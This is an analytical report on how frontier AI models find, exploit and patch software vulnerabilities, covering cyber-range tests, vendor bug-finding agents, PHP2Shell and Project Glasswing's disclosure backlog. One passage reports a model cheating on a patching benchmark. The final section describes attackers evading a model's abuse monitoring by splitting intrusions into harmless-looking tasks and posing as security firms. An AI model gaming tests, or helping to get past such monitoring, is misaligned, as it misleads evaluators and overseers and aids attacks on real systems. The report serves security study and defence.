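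The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route open. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

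This is the best public evidence that a model can carry out a full attack on a reasonably secure network, and it comes from a public body with no model to sell. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience. But no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start.

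The missing security team matters most for the balance between attackers and defenders. During a five-hour attack, a team would have several chances to notice the intruder and disconnect a computer or cancel a stolen password. Irregular's results suggest that a team could make a difference. On its short challenges, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded at exploiting flaws and attacking simulated networks, but it avoided detection only 52% of the time. A range with active defenders, and perhaps defensive AI, would measure the balance much more directly.

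The institute also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a criminal could do with the public version. The result is more relevant to models without such safeguards. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind in running attacks, as Microsoft's report found, one with abilities similar to GPT-6 Astra's could be available around April 2027.

### Few tests of fixing flaws

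Companies have published much less about how well their models repair software. In October 2025, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 write patches for flaws from CyberGym, then had Claude compare them with the patches people had written. Claude judged 15% to be equivalent. Patching is hard because the change has to remove the flaw without breaking the program's intended behavior, which the model often has to infer from the code.

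The 15% may be too low, because programmers can often fix a flaw in several ways and a good patch may look nothing like the human one. It could be too high if Claude was lenient with its own work, although Anthropic's staff checked a sample of the highest-scoring patches by hand and found that they worked the same way as the human ones. A more reliable test would be to run each patched program and check that the flaw was gone and everything else still worked.

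Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, scored separately whether a model's code worked and whether it was secure. He gave 200 real tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities to Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in June 2026. The model produced working code in 59.8% of them and a secure fix in 19.0%, an average result among the models on his leaderboard. It also ran out of time and cheated more often than any model before it, but it solved four tasks that no other model had. Compagna argues that Anthropic's main cyber tests mostly measure offense.

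His result shows that a model can score well on exploits without writing good patches, but it probably understates how much Anthropic's best model could help defenders. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, and Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 that block some cybersecurity work. Those safeguards may have caused some of Fable 5's failures. Testing Mythos 5 on the same 200 tasks would help show whether they did.

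Newer announcements show the same imbalance. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as better at both finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but the scores that Bot Mutiny lists from it are for finding, reproducing and exploiting them. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra write patches for the zero-days it found in browser and operating system tests, but the system card's account of those tests includes no score for the patches.

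Exploits are easier to grade, which may be part of the reason. A test can check whether an exploit retrieved a hidden file, but a patch can remove the flaw and still slow the program down or cause trouble months later. Other defensive work is even harder to score. In 2025, Anthropic called for more tests of defensive skills and listed sorting security alerts and designing secure networks among the areas to explore. The evidence it could offer at the time was mostly customers' experience. HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports, said Sonnet 4.5 had cut the average time its AI agents took to process a new report by 44%.

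## Bug-finding agents at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft run bug-finding agents, some of which also write patches. The agents search software that people use, so their results, unlike those of most controlled tests, can include flaws that have been fixed. Finding a new flaw helps defenders only if the fix reaches users before an attacker finds the same flaw.

### Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender

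Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, grew out of research by Google DeepMind and Project Zero on using language models to look for vulnerabilities. By November 2024 it had found its first vulnerability in real software, a memory error in the widely used database engine SQLite. According to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found other types of flaws.

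In 2025, Google's Big Sleep found another critical flaw in SQLite, which Google said only attackers had known about, according to The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google Cloud wrote that the attackers were about to use the flaw and that Google "cut it off beforehand". Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

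If Google's account is right, this result would be a gain for defenders, because the fix came before the attack. But Google's threat intelligence team had contributed to the discovery, so the case doesn't show that Big Sleep would have found the flaw without a lead. Google also refused to share any details of how it foiled the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how close the attackers were or how much of the work Big Sleep did.

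CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes patches for software flaws. It examines the code with conventional tools, including fuzzers and programs that trace how data moves through software, then changes it to remove the flaw. A second language model, which Google calls a judge, compares the old and new versions to check that the program still does its job. If the judge finds a problem, CodeMender revises the patch. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that CodeMender also checks the patch for style and for new faults before a person sees it.

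In its first six months, CodeMender produced 72 patches that Google submitted to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code, according to APH Networks' *Google DeepMind launches an AI agent to fix code vulnerabilities automatically*. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that maintainers had accepted "many" of CodeMender's patches and that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Acceptance by a maintainer is better evidence than a benchmark score, because maintainers have to maintain the patched code. But 72 patches in six months is a small number, and human review limits how quickly it can grow.

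Google has since connected CodeMender to its OSS-Fuzz project. Google acknowledges in *From finding to fixing* that finding more vulnerabilities adds to the burden on maintainers. OSS-Fuzz used to send maintainers a report of a problem, and with CodeMender it also looks for the cause and supplies a finished patch. Google now also sells CodeMender to businesses, and Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* specifies that developers review and approve CodeMender's patches.

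### OpenAI's Aardvark, now Codex Security

OpenAI's agent combines finding and fixing. It launched as Aardvark in October 2025 and became Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI, it does not rely on fuzzing but reads code and runs tests much as a human researcher would. It works in four steps:

1. It reads a project's entire code and writes a threat model, which sets out what the software does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The project's developers can correct this document.
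2. It checks each commit, or saved change to the code, against the threat model and the rest of the project. When it first connects to a project, it also goes through the earlier commits.
3. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no harm.
4. It attaches a proposed patch to the finding for a person to review.

In OpenAI's own test, Aardvark found 92% of the flaws that were already known or that OpenAI had planted in a set of projects. This figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a tool that flagged every line of code would score 100%. By launch, Aardvark had also found ten open-source software flaws that received entries in the CVE list.

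OpenAI reported larger numbers in March in *Codex Security now in research preview*. It said the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and reported 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones, or roughly one for every hundred commits. OpenAI did not say how many of these flaws customers had confirmed or fixed. It also said the false positive rate had fallen by more than 50%, which could mean a fall from 80% to 40%, which would still waste much of a security team's time, or from 10% to 5%, which would let the team trust nearly every report.

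The number of CVE entries had risen to 14 by then. That number is hard to compare with the 11,353 serious findings, because a flaw in a company's private code usually gets no public entry. Other people had also reported two of the 14, a small sign that independent searches can find the same flaws. If defenders find the same flaws as each other, attackers probably find some of them too.

In the most encouraging example, the agent found a critical error in how one of OpenAI's own systems checked which customer a user belonged to. The security team patched it within hours, compared with a median of 43 days in Verizon's study. OpenAI controlled the code and the computers running it, so it did not need to notify a maintainer or wait for anyone else to install an update. The agent is likely to help organizations with that control most.

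### Microsoft's MDASH

In May 2026, Microsoft announced a system with the code name MDASH, which uses more than 100 specialized agents and several AI models. Some of its developers came from the team that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) divides the work into five stages:

1. *Prepare.* The system indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
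2. *Scan.* Agents that Microsoft calls auditors look for possible flaws and record their evidence.
3. *Validate.* Other agents, the debaters, produce arguments for and against each finding. A suspicion that a different model cannot refute gets more weight.
4. *Dedupe.* The system merges reports of the same flaw.
5. *Prove.* Where possible, it builds an input that triggers the flaw and runs it.

Microsoft credits MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle network connections and logins. Four were critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Microsoft presented all 16 as part of its May security update, but wrote in a more detailed account that it had patched two of the critical ones in April. Either way, users had fixes available when they learned about the flaws.

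One of those two was in a service that handles encrypted connections such as VPNs. The service copied a record containing the address of a block of memory, but did not copy the block itself. It then released the block twice, once for the original record and once for the copy, which can corrupt a program's data and let an attacker take control. An attacker needed only two messages and no password. The relevant code was spread over six files, and the best clue was that another part of the program handled the same situation correctly. Microsoft argues that a system relying on a single model tends to miss such flaws.

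Microsoft also tested MDASH on a private driver with 21 planted flaws, which it uses in job interviews. MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms. This result is more informative than OpenAI's 92% because it covers both missed flaws and false alarms, and no model could have seen the code in training. But it was a single run on one sample program, and planted flaws may be easier to recognize than accidental ones.

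In another test, Microsoft gave the system old versions of two Windows components. The system found 96% of the 28 flaws Microsoft had confirmed in the first component over five years, and all seven in the second. Microsoft cautions that these results do not predict how many future flaws the system will find. They may also overstate its ability, since Microsoft designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, and wrote an add-on for proving flaws in the first component. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of some of the flaws.

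Microsoft concludes that AI discovery has become "production-grade defense" and that the lasting advantage comes from the system around the model. Whether that favors defenders depends on who can build such a system. Microsoft used models available to anyone to get its score on CyberGym, the public test of reproducing known flaws, so a capable attacker could build something similar. But Microsoft also has the private source code of Windows and engineers who know its unwritten rules, so deSouza's argument that defenders know their own systems better than attackers do looks fairly strong in this case.

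The last of the five stages proves that a flaw exists rather than fixing it. Taesoo Kim of Microsoft says MDASH also proposes fixes, but the results Microsoft highlighted in May were all about finding flaws.

### Patch the Planet

In June 2026, OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a program to help with the work that follows the discovery of a flaw. It pairs OpenAI's models, including Codex Security, with engineers from the security company Trail of Bits. They first ask the maintainers of an open-source project what help they want, then search for flaws, confirm them, write and test patches, and coordinate disclosure. The maintainers decide which patches to accept. Early participants included Python and cURL, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on.

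According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because the models also produce "a high volume of false positives". Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose of security findings" that overstretched maintainers must sort through. The program's results are therefore evidence of what models and experts can do together, and a maintainer running the same models alone might mostly get more work.

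The experts used AI to set up a fuzzing lab in less than a day, which they estimated would normally take at least several weeks. They also built a system that takes past vulnerabilities from the public record and searches other code for similar ones. That could help find the variants of known flaws that Google described as a problem in 2024, though attackers can search the same public record.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* page gives the program's newest totals, covering 65 projects. The teams had identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. The accepted patches equal about 69% of all patches produced and 24% of the number of issues. The 24% figure is hard to interpret because some issues may be false alarms or duplicates, one patch may fix several issues, and some issues may still be awaiting a fix. These totals are still more useful than most company figures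 because they cover the work from discovery to acceptance, though not whether users installed the patched versions. OpenAI also reports committing $17 million in credits and support for open-source security, but doesn't report the cost of each accepted patch.

During a safety evaluation, GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new exploits. According to OpenAI, the patch prompted five of the six teams entered against Firefox to withdraw, and nobody successfully exploited the browser there. If those skilled teams were all relying on the same flaw, one search by a defender blocked all five. People and AI would also have found that flaw independently, so a criminal could have found it too.

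OpenAI's researchers also found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Three had been in the code for only days when the researchers found them and Google fixed them. This is an early example of the prevention that Carlini and colleagues hope for, although it requires constantly checking the code as it changes.

The same work shows how closely finding flaws is tied to exploiting them. GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and built 24 exploits that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer. The exploits helped the researchers prove which findings were serious, but criminals would want them too. By May 2026, Google had already traced at least one zero-day to attackers' use of AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said there were "probably many more" for every one it could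 trace, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Patch the Planet faced a much larger test in October 2026, when the PHP project fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Researchers called the pair PHP2Shell. About 70% of websites use PHP, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

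Both flaws involve how PHP handles errors. PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. With the first flaw, if a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. In one common server setup with default settings, an attacker could exploit this without logging in. After a fatal error, the second flaw could let PHP use memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

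The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer saw early signs of the first flaw before AI did, in 2024, while fixing something an outside audit had found. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or giving attackers a new way to overload a server. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

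The security company Calif began auditing PHP for Patch the Planet on July 30, 2026. On August 11, it reported that an attacker could use the problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the foundation made the fix its top priority. Wiz, another security company, reported another method of attack on August 24. Staff eventually worked on the fix around the clock and through weekends.

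Building an exploit therefore helped the defenders, because it turned a theoretical worry into an emergency. Whittaker credits Calif's working exploits to its researchers and "a fresh sprinkling of AI", so the case is not evidence that an agent could do this alone. A scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year apparently did not have the same effect, because the foundation mentions it but credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear.

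The PHP project gave large web hosts the fixes privately and planned to release them to everyone on October 22. But the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online on October 20, and the project released the fixes a day early, as EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports. The release came 71 days after Calif's report, within the usual 90-day limit but about two years after the first warning signs.

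Amazon detected an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, before the leak and four days before the release, according to Poireault (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Whittaker thinks that highly skilled attackers had either stolen details or found the flaws themselves. If they found them independently, defenders had lost their head start before most websites could get a fix.

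*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers became much more active soon after the release. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says they had had only "limited success" by October 23. By October 26, the researcher Adel Karimi had recorded a successful attack on decoy servers he had set up. According to *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (Red Code, 2026), the attacker first made a server reveal part of its memory and then used addresses found there to run code. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) covers the situation in late October.

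Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, which control traffic into a network, and had breached a network linked to the US government. The report is compatible with the absence of mass attacks, since a capable group can do serious damage with a few well-chosen targets.

Whittaker concluded on October 30 that coordinated disclosure had worked and had probably prevented many break-ins, but that "we got lucky". The flaws were hard to exploit. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria believed that none of the publicly available exploits worked, while Calif and Trail of Bits kept their working versions private. The WordPress flaws of July had affected fewer sites, but mass attacks began within two days. The early fixes for large hosts, the difficulty of the exploit or both could explain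 the difference, so the outcome is only modest evidence that AI-assisted discovery protected the web. People in the industry still disagreed about the danger in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction.

The episode also shows how much work AI-assisted research creates for a small team. Between July 1 and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVE entries and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a team member has to read each report and try to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. AI helps the team sort the reports, but a person works on every patch.

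Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release, and the project was still preparing its fix in mid-November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On November 19, the project had patches for seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire described another flaw that reopened the original attack route (2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). A site owner who had promptly installed the October update was vulnerable again within about a month.

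## Project Glasswing and the gap between finding and fixing

PHP's small security team struggled to keep up with AI-assisted reports, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given many other open-source maintainers the same problem. By November 2, about seven months after launch, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software alone and knew of patches for 629.

### How the project works

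The first partners to get Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Most of the project's roughly 200 members use the model to search their own software. Anthropic separately searches open-source projects and depends on their maintainers to accept fixes.

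In Anthropic's open-source work, Claude first scans the code and lists candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem and rates how serious it is. If the flaw is real and has no fix yet, the maintainers get a detailed report and must then write, test and release a patch. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, which Anthropic sends them directly.

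As usual in coordinated disclosure, Anthropic keeps the details secret at first. Its limit in 2026 is 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Until then, it lists each finding in a public ledger as a hash, a short code computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but changing a single word would change the hash, so anyone can check that the report Anthropic eventually publishes is the original. A hash cannot show that a flaw is real or serious, so outsiders have to take most of Anthropic's totals on trust until the details come out.

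### The results of May 2026

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, after scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. The numbers fell steeply between discovery and repair:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by an outside firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
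| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a check, so they are not simply a subset of the 1,094. The table also leaves out reports of less serious flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for all severities on the same date: 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches.

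About 91% of the findings that people checked were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated that if the same rates applied to the rest, the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That estimate would be too high if people checked the most convincing findings first.

One of the confirmed flaws, now patched, was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that could forge certificates, which browsers rely on to confirm a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

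Anthropic said the number of patches was small partly because most maintainers were still within their 90 days and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged "a genuine problem": its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that already have a patch, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

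Later figures suggest that the 90-day limit was not the main reason. The period had ended by August 20 for all 1,596 reports made by May 22. In early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches for reports of any date. Even if all 421 were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, since Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and some reports were probably wrong or duplicates.

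### Faster fixes at Mozilla and other companies

The partners' results are separate from the open-source figures. In the first month, partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

The partners' total has since grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based the count on a survey that only some partners answered, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high, because partners that found little may have been less likely to answer. The total also counts flaws found and verified, so it doesn't show how many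 the partners fixed.

Mozilla's results are more useful because they include the number of fixes. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, its April release. Anthropic says this is more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average, and quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

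Anthropic's business customers also fixed flaws quickly with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. They used it through Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, and patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the tool's launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the tool traces how data moves through a program, explains how to reproduce each flaw it finds and estimates how likely the flaw is to be real. The customer can then work through the fix with Claude.

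Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies using Claude Security fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. This explanation is plausible, but the 2,100 can't be compared directly with the 75 patches in the table. The 75 includes only high and critical flaws, while Anthropic didn't break down the 2,100 by severity or report how many flaws the tool had found in total.

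Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla pays engineers to maintain it and decides when to release new versions. Staff and control over the code therefore probably matter more than whether the code is public. Anthropic's experience with its own systems fits this. It has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much less serious than an exploitable flaw.

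### Schneier on missing patches and withheld data

Bruce Schneier had argued that each fix removes a flaw forever. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but wrote in June that "almost none of them has been patched". He found "something fishy about the data" and considered it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

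Anthropic's May report had already addressed some of this. Anthropic's reason for withholding details is sound for any single unpatched flaw, since attackers could use the description. The reason is weaker for statistics, because Anthropic could publish figures such as how long patches take at each severity level without identifying any flaw. It has since expanded the ledger and added a comparison of severity ratings, which has made it easier for critics to check its work.

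Schneier's claim about other models is harder to defend. Mythos Preview did clearly better than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, and a reader of his blog pointed out that he could not be sure of his claim without the data he said was missing. He has a point about the publicity, though, because Anthropic wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

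### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

The most detailed outside criticism comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in September and counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, as well as 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. The number of withdrawals made him doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings its partner firms had reviewed were real.

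The 202 fixes amount to 0.8% of all findings. That percentage is better evidence of a delay before reports reached maintainers than of how well maintainers responded. According to the ledger, maintainers had received only about 2,300 of the reports, and more than 23,000 findings had not reached the ledger at all.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the maintainers are right, Anthropic's totals for serious flaws are much too high.

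Anthropic replies on its dashboard that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. It also reports that Claude's rating exactly matched the outside security firm's in 88% of 1,868 cases. But those cases come from the ledger, which excludes findings the firms rejected. Many that the firms downgraded may be missing too, because Anthropic gives priority to reporting the most serious flaws. In the May results, which included rejected and downgraded findings, only 62% of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical kept that rating. The May figure is probably the better guide to how reliable an unchecked rating is, unless the models have improved a lot since then.

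### Why the dashboard and the ledger disagree

Garrity found another discrepancy in September. The dashboard showed 421 patches, but the ledger listed only 202 findings as fixed. He suspected that Anthropic had prepared the ledger partly with AI and had not reviewed it enough.

The glossary suggests a more ordinary reason. The dashboard counts every patch Anthropic knows about, while the ledger omits a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. A recently patched flaw could therefore be in the dashboard's total but still be listed in the ledger as only reported.

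The November figures partly support this. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's newer count of 4,866 findings reported to maintainers and 217 fixed. The total of 5,083 is four fewer than the number of reports on the dashboard. The dashboard also counted 629 patches, 412 more than the ledger marked as fixed, so the ledger probably labels those 412 flaws as reported.

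However, the disclosure period can't explain the whole difference. Anthropic is supposed to publish the details around 45 days after a patch, so most of the 421 flaws that had patches in early September should have been public by late October. The ledger listed only 217 fixes on November 2. Anthropic may be slow to update the ledger, which it does in occasional batches, or it may have extended some of the deadlines, but the public record doesn't show which.

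The dashboard is therefore probably closer to the real number of patches. VulnCheck also searched public records, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVE entries to Anthropic. That is more than twice the 217 fixes in the ledger, which also suggests that the ledger's count is too low.

### Duplicates and exploited flaws

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own, so the increase mainly shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws more than once. Garrity emphasized the increase in VulnCheck's November post, but took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

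Better evidence supports Garrity's concern about delay. In September, he counted 18 flaws that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Earlier, VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

The duplicates also took up maintainers' time. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them. By November 2, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the dashboard showed 3,225, so maintainers had probably received well over a thousand reports that were repeats or mistakes.

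VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws with CVE entries, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. That share is much smaller than the roughly 6% that Ezra and Zhang cite for published vulnerabilities in general. The low share could also mean that coordinated disclosure worked, because maintainers often had a patch ready before attackers heard of the flaw. Many of the entries are also weeks or months old, so attackers have had less time to exploit those flaws.

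### What cURL's maintainer received

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, has twice reported on Anthropic's findings. In the earlier case, which Garrity describes, three of the five vulnerabilities Mythos flagged were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

The later case followed a change in how Anthropic sends out reports. Anthropic wrote on October 8, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings, so it launched OSS Scanner, which sends a project's maintainers reports straight from the model. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as an optional fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

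On November 6, Stenberg said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 34 were public by then. Of those, cURL had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged nine. About a quarter of the public reports it had judged were therefore real vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, which looks hard to reconcile with this. Part of the difference is that Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms it, even if the maintainer considers it outside the project's security rules and will not fix it. A maintainer applies a stricter test based on whether an attacker could use the bug in practice. cURL is also unusually well tested, so it may have few serious flaws left and a higher share of false alarms than most projects. One project cannot show that the overall rate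 is wrong, but it does show that an individual maintainer can waste a lot of work even when that rate is high.

Garrity argues that OSS Scanner shifts the work of checking reports onto the maintainers the project had promised to help. That is true, but only maintainers who sign up take on this work, and some may prefer a quick unchecked report to a checked one months later. The service is a poor fit for overworked volunteers, who need help most.

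### Finding has outpaced checking and patching

Anthropic's totals for open-source flaws of all severities show where the work has piled up. The September figure for reports comes from the ledger, and the others come from the dashboard:

| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
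| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The share of reports with a known patch rose from 6% to about 18%, then fell to 12% as Anthropic sent out thousands of new reports. Many of these were still too recent to judge fairly in November, and Anthropic had sent most of the 5,087 reports without an outside check.

A large backlog also forms before maintainers hear about a flaw. Between October 8 and November 2, the number of suspected flaws grew by about 9,000, but outside firms reviewed only about 400 more. By November 2, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received reports of just 1,862 of them through this route. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic acknowledges that many more are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

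Flaws have therefore become easy to find, but checking and fixing them still takes skilled people a lot of time. Optimists can cite Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one release, while pessimists can cite the open-source projects, where about seven in eight reports had no known patch by November. Mythos Preview contributed to both results, so staffing and control over the code probably explain much of the difference. This is some evidence that AI will help well-resourced defenders sooner than volunteers, contrary to what Google expected in 2024.

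AI may also reduce the work of fixing vulnerabilities. Many partners already use Mythos Preview to draft patches, according to SecurityBrief. But The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and the security company Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. Someone still has to review the patches, and users then have to install the new version, a step that Anthropic's dashboard does not measure.

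## Company reports of attackers misusing AI

Patching records cover only defenders. The companies' main evidence about attackers comes from their reports on people they have caught misusing AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all published such reports but have drawn quite different conclusions from similar cases.

### How a company notices an attacker

A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognize signs of abuse, flag suspicious activity. Investigators then review the account to work out what its owner was trying to do. If they find an attack, the company typically bans the account and shares what it learned with the authorities and other companies.

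Telling attackers from ordinary users is hard. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or part of an attack. OpenAI therefore looks at how an account behaves over time, not only at single requests. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 took advantage of this ambiguity by dividing each break-in into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and by claiming to work for security firms.

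Google and Microsoft can also find AI misuse by examining attacks on victims. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the May edition of a regular report by its threat intelligence group, draws on break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated as well as on activity in Gemini. Microsoft uses what its security products and staff detect. Investigators who start from a break-in can find attacks that used any company's model, but they have to infer the role of AI from what the attackers left behind. A model developer can read the requests attackers send to its model but often can't find out what happened next. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it could not independently verify what the people it banned had done elsewhere.

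In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit, the first confirmed case of its kind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google did not believe that they had used Gemini, according to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If Google was right, monitoring Gemini accounts would not have uncovered the exploit.

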